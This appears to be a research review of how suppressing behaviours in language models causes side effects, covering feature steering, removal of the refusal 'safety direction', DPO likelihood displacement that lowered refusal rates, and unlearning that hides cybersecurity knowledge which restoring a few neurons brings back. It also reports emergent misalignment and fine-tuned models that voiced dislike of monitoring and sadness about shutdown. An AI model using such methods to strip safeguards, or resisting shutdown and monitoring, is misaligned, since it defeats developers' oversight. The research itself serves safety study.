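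Danilov and colleagues give two reasons why ablating a single feature may not remove a behaviour. The first, which Shi and colleagues also describe, is that a concept can be split across several features. Based on measurements of similar autoencoders, Danilov and colleagues assume an average of two or three features for each of the model's concepts. If three features carry a concept equally, ablating one leaves two-thirds of it in place, which may be enough to produce the behaviour. The second reason is that the model stores the same information at several tokens, so it can recover from one token what a developer has removed from another.

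If ablating a feature leaves every other behaviour unchanged, the ablation may therefore simply have been too weak to matter.

Danilov and colleagues steered along each feature in both directions, at twice its highest recorded strength, and had a language model describe the changes. They found 92 features, across three layers, that made writing more vivid and literary when amplified. Subtracting 11 of these made the prose plainer, but it also made the model write more like the assistant, interrupting stories to comment on them or giving the characters the assistant's manner. Nine of the 11 features are almost never active when the model is speaking as the assistant, so examining the texts that activate them would not reveal this effect.

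A push this strong can change a model's style regardless of its direction. The team tested 50 random directions in each of the three layers, and 86 of the 150 changed the style consistently enough to pass their filter. None of them brought out the assistant, which suggests that the effect depends on the particular features. Two human annotators checked a sample of the judge's decisions and agreed with each other 93% of the time. The judge matched the first annotator's labels 92% of the time.

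Ablating one feature can leave too much of the behaviour in place, while subtracting its direction is more likely to suppress the behaviour but can bring out a new one. Ablating the whole group of features that carry a concept might avoid both problems, provided the developer can find them all and none of them supports anything else. The Qwen experiment used subtraction, but it shows that the second condition can fail, since its three features mattered for recipes as well as philosophy.

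### Do finer units reduce side effects?

Sparse autoencoder features are finer units than ordinary steering vectors, but the evidence so far suggests that using them mostly replaces some side effects with others. Suppressing a feature for disclaimers made the model write in a collective voice, and suppressing features for literary style brought out the assistant persona. Korznikov and colleagues found that, at high strengths, steering with autoencoder features weakened refusal about as much as steering in random directions. None of these experiments compares a single feature with an ordinary vector that suppresses the same behaviour by the same amount, while also measuring many other behaviours. Features may therefore still have fewer side effects overall, with researchers mainly publishing the striking ones.

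The case for steering finer units is strongest when researchers choose them by their tested effects. Anthropic's "multiple perspectives" feature reduced several biases with only small measured side effects, and the researchers identified it only after running every feature through the same tests.

Another way to choose features is to trace how they affect one another. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, did this in FLUX.1, a model that turns random noise into a picture over several steps. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of one part of a layer from its input, and traced which earlier features contributed to a chosen target feature. In one experiment, they changed the strength of the traced features to counter FLUX.1's tendency to draw an object in its usual colour when the prompt asks for another. With the same number of interventions,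 steering the traced features corrected the colour more often than steering the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than steering features chosen for being active at the same time as the target. Steering several well-chosen features can therefore work better than steering one, even though a single feature is the finer unit.

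## Suppressing claims of consciousness and its effect on beliefs about other minds

Many chatbots deny being conscious because their developers trained them to. One reason is that a model claiming to have feelings could reinforce delusions in vulnerable users. Claims of consciousness are a narrow kind of output, so suppressing them is a good way to test whether suppression also changes what a model says about related subjects, such as the minds of animals.

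Developers disagree about how firmly a model should deny being conscious. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argues that AI systems have no feelings and that companies must not train them to act as though they do. He criticises Anthropic, which calls questions about Claude's consciousness "deeply uncertain" in its published principles for the model. Experiments on this subject measure only what models say, so they can't settle the dispute.

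### Two ways to bring the claims back

The most direct evidence comes from Kim, Street and colleagues, researchers at Google and several universities. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), they removed the refusal direction from three small chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B) and asked the models about minds. In July 2026 they posted a larger study of the same models that also used a steering vector for claiming to be conscious.

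The team found the refusal direction, which it calls the "safety direction", using 260 harmful requests that had almost nothing to do with AI minds. About 89% were for help with malicious acts, and 253 had the lowest possible rating for anthropomorphism. The subject matter of these requests is therefore unlikely to explain any effect on claims of consciousness.

The researchers built the consciousness vector by taking the difference between the averages for examples that claimed consciousness and examples that denied it, 2,472 in total, and added it at every token in one layer. For each model, they looked for a setting that raised the model's ratings of its own mind by two to seven points out of ten and kept its MMLU score within four percentage points of the original. The rise in self-ratings therefore partly reflects this selection, so the changes in other answers are more informative.

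Most of the questions came from a psychological questionnaire about anthropomorphism. It asks, for example, to what extent a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). The team added questions about chatbots, humans and the model itself, and put each one to each model 100 times. These are the averages across the three models:

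| Whose mind | Unmodified models | Safety direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.42 | 4.38 | 6.98 |
| Technology, such as cars and robots | 1.93 | 3.64 | 6.65 |
| Nature, such as mountains and the wind | 2.27 | 4.29 | 6.98 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.07 | 7.56 | 7.03 |

Removing the safety direction and adding the consciousness vector both raised the models' ratings for everything except humans, where neither change was statistically significant. A sample of 500 US adults gave animals an average rating of 6.25. The unmodified models rated animals 2.2 points lower. Removing the safety direction brought their ratings within 0.7 points of the adults' average, and adding the consciousness vector raised them to 1.3 points above it.

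Belief in the supernatural rose too. The team asked the models to rate the existence of 13 things, including ghosts, karma and the Loch Ness monster, from 0 (definitely does not exist) to 3 (definitely does). The average rating rose from 1.20 to 1.63 after removal and to 2.11 after steering. Belief in God rose by about a third of a point on a six-point scale with either intervention, although Gemma-2-2B's answer did not change.

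### Reasoning about what other people think

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what somebody else believes, wants or intends. In people it is closely tied to attributing minds to things, so suppressing mind attribution in a model might also damage its theory of mind. Kim and colleagues tested this with stories followed by questions about the characters' mental states. Removing the safety direction did not significantly change the results on any of three tests.

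The July study repeated two of these tests. Removing the safety direction again made no clear difference. Adding the consciousness vector lowered accuracy from 40.5% to about 33.7% on a test that involves tracking who knows where an object is, a statistically significant fall. Accuracy on the other test fell from 78.6% to 74.3%, which could be chance. The team concludes that social reasoning remains intact under both interventions, but its figures support this only for removing the safety direction.

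### How training rotates the directions

The team also looked for signs of the side effect in Llama's activations. They compared the chat model with its pretrained base model. In each, they measured the angle between the safety direction, which points towards refusing, and a direction for attributing minds to things other than humans.

Averaged over all layers, the angle between the directions for refusal and other minds was about 100 degrees in the base model and 110 degrees in the chat model. The cosines of these angles are about −0.17 and −0.34, so a push of one unit towards refusal lowers the reading for other minds by about 0.17 in the base model and 0.34 in the chat model. The angle between refusal and the model's own consciousness increased less, from 94 to 99 degrees, and the angle between refusal and theory of mind barely changed on average.

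Kim and colleagues illustrated the rotation with only the last layer, where the angle grew from 97 to 122 degrees. The average across layers is a better measure of the rotation's size.

The researchers used a placebo test to check whether training had simply changed how the model represents robots or animals. They kept the same subjects but replaced mental properties with ordinary ones, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed. The direction for these properties did not rotate significantly. The angle between the safety and mind directions might also reflect a general opposition between saying no and saying yes, because the safety examples contrast "I can't help" with "Sure, I can help" and the mind examples contrast "I believe" with "I don't think". The placebo result is evidence against this if the placebo examples also contrast an affirmation with a denial, because the opposition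 should then have appeared there too.

The rotation is evidence of a link between refusal and talk about minds, but it comes from one model. The significance tests treat Llama's 32 layers as independent observations, even though each layer builds on the one before, so the tiny p-values overstate the certainty. The chat model also differs from the base model in all of its instruction training, and the angles can't show which part caused the change.

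### What partly undoing safety training can identify

The team's central claim is that training models to deny their own minds also makes them deny that other things have minds. The experiment tests this only indirectly, by removing one direction from models that are already trained. Safety training changes many things, however, and the direction may also affect other behaviour. A direct test would train two copies of a base model on material that differs only in whether it includes examples of denying consciousness.

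Results for the individual models also complicate the claim. The figures for the model's own mind in this table are averages of five questions, about whether it is conscious, sentient, an agent or a person and whether it has a soul:

| Model | Own mind, before → after removal | Animals, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.7 → 6.0 | 6.2 → 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.6 → 7.6 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
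| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 → 0.8 | 2.9 → 4.1 |

In Gemma-2-9B, removing the safety direction raised the rating for animals by 1.2 points, but the model still attributed almost no mind to itself. Its rating for its own consciousness rose only from 0.00 to 0.15, and most of the small rise in its average self-rating came from the question about being an agent. In this model, at least, the change in answers about animals can't have depended on a change in answers about its own consciousness. More likely, both depend on the safety direction, to different degrees.

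Llama's unmodified rating for animals, 6.23, was also almost exactly the human average. The shortfall in the pooled figures comes entirely from the two Gemma models, but the team measured the rotation only in Llama, so the strongest evidence from activations comes from the model that showed the least suppression.

The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They write that removing the safety direction has similar effects to adding the consciousness vector, but that future work must test whether self-attribution causes the other changes. Other safety objectives could independently affect several of these answers.

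An overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the state of ai consciousness research*, gives another clue that the two are connected. It describes an intervention that flattened both a model's reports of its own experience and its narration of another character's experience. The overview suggests that the intervention may have affected language about experience in general. This explanation would also fit much of the Google team's data, without assuming that the model's view of itself plays a special role.

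### Adding a vector and subtracting one

A developer who wants fewer claims of consciousness would subtract the consciousness vector, but the Google team only added it. If the effects were linear, subtraction would lower the ratings for animals and oceans. However, Gemma-2-9B already gave its own consciousness the lowest possible rating, so subtraction could not lower that rating. Llama would be a better model for this test because it started near the middle of the scale.

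Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, did steer in both directions, though with different features. They told Llama 3.3 70B to keep its attention on its own act of focusing, and then asked whether it was conscious. While it answered, they suppressed or amplified two to four sparse autoencoder features for deception and roleplay at a time. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified.

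A developer might well suppress deception features to make a model more honest, without intending to change what it says about itself. The side effect would also be easy to miss. When Berg and colleagues dropped the instruction about focusing and instead gave the model a history-writing task, asked it for ideas about consciousness, or used no preparation, it never claimed to be conscious, whichever way they steered it.

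Berg and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that the model may be playing a role when it denies having experiences. They support this with TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, on which the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. But this comparison doesn't show that suppression made the model more truthful than usual, because amplification could account for the whole difference. The features' labels may also be misleading, as Anthropic found with its immigration feature. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a simpler account, in which steering partly undoes the training to deny consciousness. However, they found little change in how readily the model produced violent, sexual or otherwise disallowed content, which makes a general loss of safety training less likely.

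Training against denial can also affect what a model reports about its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether models can detect a concept researchers injected into their activations. Fine-tuning models to affirm that they have internal states improved detection in four of five models, and fine-tuning them to affirm a "functional analogue" of such states improved it in all five. Perhaps training a model to deny internal states also makes it less likely to report changes it can detect. A model trained to affirm them might also report changes that never happened, so the rate of false alarms matters here too.

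### More belief in minds, or higher ratings for everything

Adding the consciousness vector almost erased the models' distinctions between different things. Before steering, the models rated humans 5.1 points higher than technology on average. Afterwards the gap was 0.4 points, and Gemma-2-2B rated the minds of cars, televisions and robots above those of humans (7.14 against 6.79).

The supernatural questions show the same pattern more clearly. The unmodified models' averages ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism. After steering, all 13 averages lay between 2.05 and 2.16, so the models rated vampires about as likely to be real as hypnotism. These averages are about 70% of the way up the scale, as are most of the steered ratings for minds. If steering made the models give the same fairly high rating to every question, the results would be similar even without a specific change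 in beliefs about minds.

This effect is more specific than a general tendency to agree. Steering barely changed accuracy on true-or-false questions about facts in a story, where a model that always answered "true" would have done badly. Some of the survey questions about hope are also worded negatively, such as "I rarely count on good things happening to me", and are reverse-scored. Indiscriminate agreement would partly cancel out across the two wordings, yet hope and optimism still rose. The vector might instead make the models rate doubtful or subjective claims more highly, without changing their answers to questions that have a clear answer.

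Removing the safety direction flattened the ratings much less, with humans still first, animals second and technology last. This result is therefore better evidence that safety training affects attributions of mind in particular. The best check would be to ask the modified models to rate physical properties, such as the durability of a soap bubble, to see whether the interventions raise ratings in general. The placebo test used properties of this kind to compare directions.

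### What the survey answers mean

A model's survey answers are not necessarily beliefs in the sense that people have them. They would matter more if they predicted what the model does, such as how it advises a farm to house its animals. Winnie Street and Geoff Keeling, two of the researchers, told Live Science (*Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models*) that the effects on decisions need further study. Their paper cites a 2025 experiment in which models chose whether to save a sick human or a sick chimpanzee. The models gave more weight than people did to the patients' mental abilities. A model that rates those abilities differently might therefore also choose differently, but nobody has run that experiment on the steered models.

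Training can also change a model's vocabulary more than the ideas it writes about. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which credits Claude as a co-author, tested 115 models for denials of consciousness. The models that denied it most still tended to write about themes such as erasure and in-between spaces, while avoiding the word "consciousness" and similar terms. The paper concludes that training suppresses the labels but not the underlying tendency to return to the subject. Deciding which themes are close to consciousness takes a good deal of interpretation, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a low rating as proof that a concept has changed.

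The consciousness vector could also make a model answer as a human character would. Keeling told Live Science that human-like answers are "kind of unsurprising" when researchers push a model so hard towards a human point of view. The examples used to make the vector come from a dataset by Chua and colleagues and may carry other traits as well. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that models the group fine-tuned to claim consciousness also expressed sadness about being shut down, a wish for autonomy and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, although the training text contained none of these. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models.

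### Whether models should answer like the average person

The Google team treats closeness to human answers as a sign of better alignment. They compared the models with the US public on 95 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where *p* is the share of people choosing an option and *q* is the probability the model gives it:

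distance = Σ p ln(p/q)

The distance from the public's answers fell by an average of 0.31 after the safety direction was removed and 0.83 after steering. However, it can fall just because a model becomes less certain. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that gives yes a probability of 99% has a distance of about 1.18, while a model that favours neither answer, giving each 50%, has a distance of about 0.02.

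For some of the questions, the correct answer for a chatbot also differs from the typical human answer. The survey asks how often the respondent attended religious services at age 11 or 12 and whether they had a bar or bat mitzvah. A model that moves closer to human answers on these questions describes itself less accurately.

Scientists have found considerable evidence that many animal species have minds, which is a separate reason to want higher ratings for animals. The researchers worry that a model which underrates those minds could spread misinformation about animals' needs. Belief in vampires, which rose more than any other supernatural belief after steering, has no such evidence behind it. The researchers accept that suppressing some supernatural beliefs may be appropriate, but argue that people disagree about which ones are acceptable. They are more convincing when they say that a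 model should be able to discuss religion sympathetically, though it can do so without professing a belief.

### Training that separates the two

According to Live Science, the team proposes fixing the side effect with more targeted training data. Developers would still discourage models from claiming to be conscious, but would also reward them for recognising minds in animals. This might work even if the cause of the side effect remains uncertain, because it trains the neglected behaviour directly. However, it would help only with the subjects that developers thought to include, so a model could learn the right answers about cows and cheetahs without getting better at discussing religion. The team has not yet published a test of the idea.

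No independent group appears to have replicated the main result. The same team ran the March and July studies on the same three models, the largest of which has 9 billion weights. Nell Watson, an AI researcher at Singularity University, told Live Science that the findings match her own notes and that the principle applies widely, but she cautioned that developers may tune frontier models quite differently.

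## Training a model to avoid outputs

Kim and colleagues changed a model's activations to partly undo its safety training. In the training itself, developers show a model outputs to avoid and adjust its weights until those outputs become less likely. A penalty on one output can affect others, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one and depend on the same weights. Training may therefore be less precise than it seems, even though it doesn't involve choosing a direction in activation space as steering does.

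### How one penalty changes every probability

For each possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit. It converts the logits *z* into probabilities *p* with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so lowering one must raise at least one other. Which one rises depends on how training changes the logits. If a developer penalises option *k* with step size η, and each logit can move freely, the changes are

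Δz_k = −η(1 − p_k) for the penalised option

Δzᵢ = ηpᵢ for every other option

Every option except the penalised one gets a boost, in proportion to the probability it already has. Here is one step with η = 1:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C (penalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Probability × exp(change) | 1.093 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
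| Probability after | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Option B's probability falls even though the training did not penalise it. If A and B had shared C's lost probability in proportion to their own probabilities, B would have risen to 0.32. Instead, A gains everything that C loses and some of B's probability too. A second step gives about 0.80 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.01 for C, so the penalty keeps moving probability from B to A after C has almost disappeared.

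If the developer instead penalises A, the most likely option, one step gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, and both other options become more likely.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that penalising an option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely alternative. The probabilities of the remaining options tend to fall, especially when the model was already confident or the penalised option was already unlikely. Penalising a dangerous reply that the model almost never gives is therefore riskier than penalising a frequent verbal habit.

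### How a penalty reaches other prompts

Training on one prompt also changes the replies to others, because the same weights produce them all. Ren and Sutherland split the effect of one training step into three factors. If the model trains on prompt *x* with reply *y*, the change in its log probabilities on another prompt *x′* is approximately

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

*G* is the difference between the model's prediction and the training target, which produced the logit changes in the table. *K* measures how much a weight update made for *x* also changes the logits for *x′*. *A* converts those logit changes into changes in log probabilities. Side effects on neighbouring prompts depend mainly on *K*, which acts as the model's own measure of how similar two prompts are.

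Ren and Sutherland demonstrate this with handwritten digits. Training a small network to recognise a 4 also makes it more likely to classify similar-looking digits as 4s, and after many training steps it confuses 4s and 9s in particular. Their analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on another stays fairly stable during training.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, considering only the first token of each reply to keep the calculation manageable. If *K* is large for the two prompts, training a model to refuse a request for help with a weapon should also make it more likely to refuse the question about a prop knife. Penalising refusals of the prop-knife question has the opposite effect, making the model less likely to refuse the weapon request as well.

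### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Preference training pairs each penalty with a reward. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used version, the model sees a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt, and training widens the gap between their log probabilities:

gap = ln p(preferred) − ln p(rejected)

Training can make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one while lowering the probability of both. Suppose the preferred reply goes from 0.30 to 0.20 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.02. The preferred reply was three times as likely as the rejected one and is now ten times as likely, so training has succeeded by the measure it optimizes. But other replies, which nobody selected, have gained a total of 0.18 in probability.

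Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of replies similar to the preferred and rejected ones, and none of them became more likely during DPO. They suggest that the probability goes to whatever output was already most likely, which may be why some models repeat phrases after DPO. The problem is worst when the training replies come from people or another model, because such replies are often unlikely under the model being trained. Penalising replies sampled from that model is safer.

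*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, gives a narrower diagnosis. It finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected reply is an "easy negative". DPO automatically makes smaller updates once the preferred and rejected replies are well separated, but often not small enough. On this account, the problem is the uncontrolled size of the penalty, not preference training itself.

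Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred reply's probability. They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good replies and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To find out when each happens, they used prompts that ask a model to say in one word whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

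| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Some of the words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
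| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, such as one with a capital letter or a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to words that meant the opposite.

Squeezing can't explain these single-word results. The reward and the penalty apply to the same prediction, so their effects on the other words' logits cancel out, and the update only raises the preferred word's logit and lowers the rejected word's. If the logits could move freely, the preferred word would always become more likely.

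A model can't change each word's logit independently, because it computes every logit by comparing its final activation with a direction for that word. Razin and colleagues show that training a model to favour one word over another changes each word's logit in proportion to how well its direction matches the preferred word's direction minus the rejected word's. For example, suppose the directions lie on a single line from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, which points towards "Yes". If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", moving the activation one unit in that direction changes them to 0.68, 0.03 and 0.29. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" also becomes almost six times as likely as before.

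As with subtracting a steering vector, the contrast between the two examples determines where the model goes.

### Training for refusal and getting compliance

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. They had each model write two replies to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as preferred. When both replies were refusals, a separate model chose the better one. Training on these preferences with DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts the models had not been trained on.

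The models already refused most prompts, so both replies were refusals for more than 70% of them. Training therefore penalised one refusal for being slightly worse than another, much like penalising "Never" in favour of "No", and some of the probability shifted to compliant replies. Training only on the prompts where neither reply was a refusal caused the same damage.

To find the pairs responsible, the team derived a score from the activations *h* at the last layer, added up over the tokens of each reply:

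score = (Σh⁺)·(Σh⁻) − ‖Σh⁺‖²

The plus sign marks the preferred reply and the minus sign marks the rejected one. The first term is large when the two replies have similar activations. The second term corrects for the preferred reply's similarity to itself, so this score, unlike cosine similarity, changes if the two replies are swapped.

The team tested the score by training on groups of 512 pairs from two general preference datasets. Training on groups with higher scores always caused larger falls in the probability of the preferred replies. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other and the similarity of the final activations, did not predict the falls.

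Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Refusal rates rose above their starting level, so the model learned something useful from these pairs, and the smaller change from training on so few can't be the whole explanation. The rates rose more than when the team kept all the pairs and added a direct reward for the preferred replies. Results were similar with up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when the team kept more.

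Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved how well models follow instructions, which suggests that much of the likelihood displacement in ordinary training is benign. Their refusal experiment is more troubling because developers often give further safety training to models that already refuse most harmful requests.

### How unlearning disrupts activations

Preference training changes which replies a model favours. Unlearning is more ambitious and aims to remove knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) defines it as the ability to selectively "forget or suppress" particular kinds of knowledge. Suppressing a fact differs from forgetting it because the model can still contain the fact.

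*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both a widely used test of dangerous knowledge and an unlearning method called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set covers material the model should still handle normally. Training changes the weights to minimise

loss = avg ‖h_new − cu‖² over the forget set + α · avg ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain set

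Here *u* is a random vector of length 1, *c* is a large number, and h_old is the original model's activation for the same token. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards one arbitrary point, where later layers can't make much use of them. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two.

RMU lowered scores on the dangerous questions while preserving general ability in subjects such as biology and computer science. But many harmless texts are in neither the forget set nor the retain set, and how the model handles them depends on which set they resemble. A guide to securing a web server shares much of its vocabulary with a guide to attacking one. If the retain set contains only general prose, training does little to make the model treat the two guides differently.

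Researchers have reported such damage for several approaches. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes existing unlearning methods as too coarse because they affect more than the concept they target. A finer-grained method, turning down several sparse autoencoder features at once, can remove several topics, but its side effects are similar to or larger than RMU's, according to a paper summary from MATS, an AI safety research programme.

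### Hidden knowledge in unlearned models

A method can also look precise because it removes very little. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied public models that had gone through unlearning and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide dangerous knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the pair tested 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the standard format, where the model picks a letter, accuracy fell towards the 25% expected from guessing, while general performance held up.

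They then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

The study found that the methods hide knowledge in two ways. Those that score best on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular input. Certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stay weakly active on other text. Their output disrupts the calculation of the answer without erasing the knowledge.

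Other methods suppress the answer near the end of the calculation, although the models still seem to work it out in their middle layers. These methods include gradient ascent, which applies the bare penalty from the softmax example to whole texts, and NPO, which weakens the penalty as the text becomes less likely. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), these methods made neurons that respond to all kinds of text 3 to 50 times more active, and one method, TAR, made them up to several hundred times more active. The damage spread to text unrelated to cybersecurity, as one would expect from changing such widely used neurons.

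Interventions on the unlearned models are stronger evidence than changing the test format, because they show that undoing a small part of the training brings answers back. In some of the models, which each have about 460,000 neurons, restoring a few dozen of the changed neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

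In models trained with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in one consistent direction. These models had in effect learned to steer themselves whenever they read about cybersecurity. Removing that direction raised the share of questions for which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The starting figures are below half, so if they cover the same questions as the main test, these models are not among the 14, and that count understates how many models kept the knowledge.

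Ranking the correct answer first does not show that a model could help with a real attack, and the study did not test this. Suppression may still stop casual misuse, but it is much less reliable against somebody who can change the weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a few steps of hostile fine-tuning defeat current unlearning methods.

### Why real removal would affect neighbours

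The two mechanisms suggest a trade-off that ordinary test scores do not show. A backdoor that responds only to cybersecurity text leaves general performance intact, so it scores well for precision. It could still worsen answers to harmless cybersecurity questions, because it appears to respond to the subject of the text rather than the intention behind it.

In the companion study on neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove the fact about the hacking tool would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel, although other neurons might compensate.

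Infobae reports that, for this reason, a method that truly erased dangerous information might do badly in current tests, which require everything else to stay the same. Shone and Dunlap suggest separating dangerous information from the rest while the model is being trained. But in an article about GRAM, an experimental method of this kind, Anthropic warns that some capabilities with both harmful and harmless uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

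### A change of character from narrow training

Training on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, a model that has learned to give bad advice on one topic starts behaving maliciously on unrelated ones. The researchers were adding an unwanted behaviour rather than removing one, but their experiments show that training can weaken behaviour nobody was trying to change.

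OpenAI had already found features for malicious characters that became more active after such training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examines the features that became less active. It uses a sparse autoencoder with two million features, trained on a middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. The researchers recorded each feature's activity on a small set of open-ended prompts before and after training on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. They then steered the misaligned models towards each of these features separately, using a steering vector 0.4 times as long as the typical activation.

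Several features restored good behaviour. Many of the strongest respond to explanations, practical advice or the answers in question-and-answer text. The feature whose activation fell most also worked best, reducing misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model while keeping incoherent answers below 1%. All the other restoring features made the answers less coherent at the same steering strength, so strength alone can't explain why this one worked best.

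OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. It is most active on the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation, and among web pages, instructional ones activate it most strongly. Steering towards it produces clear, neutral advice, while steering away produces answers that GPT-5 described as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". Danilov and colleagues found the reverse in Gemma-3-4B, where subtracting features for literary writing made the model respond more like an assistant.

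The restoring features seem to be one protection against misbehaviour, but not the only one. When the researchers subtracted these features from the original model, many of them caused little misbehaviour. The features for malicious characters, by contrast, worked in both directions. A developer who turned down a protective feature in a healthy model might therefore see no harm and conclude that the feature was unimportant. The harm could appear later, when further training strengthens a malicious character that the feature would have suppressed.

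Unlearning might weaken the same protection. Like training on bad advice, it changes the weights using a narrow set of texts, and gradient ascent is known to alter neurons that respond to text of every kind. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona suppresses the default one, but unlearning doesn't give the model a new persona, so it may not have the same effect. The same comparison of features before and after training would show whether it does. If so, a developer could raise the assistant feature again afterwards or try to prevent the change during training, as preventative steering is meant to do.

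### Telling damage, concealment and a change of character apart

A lower score after training, whether on the targeted subject or a related one, can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, that it still has the knowledge but doesn't show it in its answers, or that it has become more likely to refuse to answer. Asking more questions of the same kind won't distinguish these cases, but retraining the model can.

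*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* summarises a test that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced in 2024 to check whether a model has lost the information it was supposed to forget. They split the facts into two groups, chosen so that learning the first would not help anyone guess the second. One dataset consists of historical events and their years. They retrained the unlearned model on the first group and tested it on the second. If the model had lost the second group, it should still have failed, but 新智元 reports that accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) uses the same kind of test.

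Two additions would extend this design to side effects. One is a set of questions on the closest harmless subjects, asked before unlearning, after it and again after the retraining. The other is a set of open-ended prompts on unrelated subjects, to detect a change of character. Compared with a control copy trained on unrelated text, the main outcomes should then look like this:

| What unlearning did | Target facts after retraining on other facts | Neighbouring subjects | Open-ended replies on unrelated subjects |
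|---|---|---|---|
| Removed only the target | Stay lost | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Removed the target and damaged its neighbours | Stay lost | Fall, and stay low after retraining | Unchanged |
| Hid the target | Return | May fall, but recover after retraining | Unchanged |
| Changed the model's character | May return | May fall if the model becomes unwilling to answer | Change in tone, advice or refusals |

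A model can show several of these outcomes at once. Gradient ascent, for example, appears to both conceal information and cause broader damage. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to answer texts, as Shone and Dunlap did, helps to show whether it lacks the information or has it but doesn't output it.

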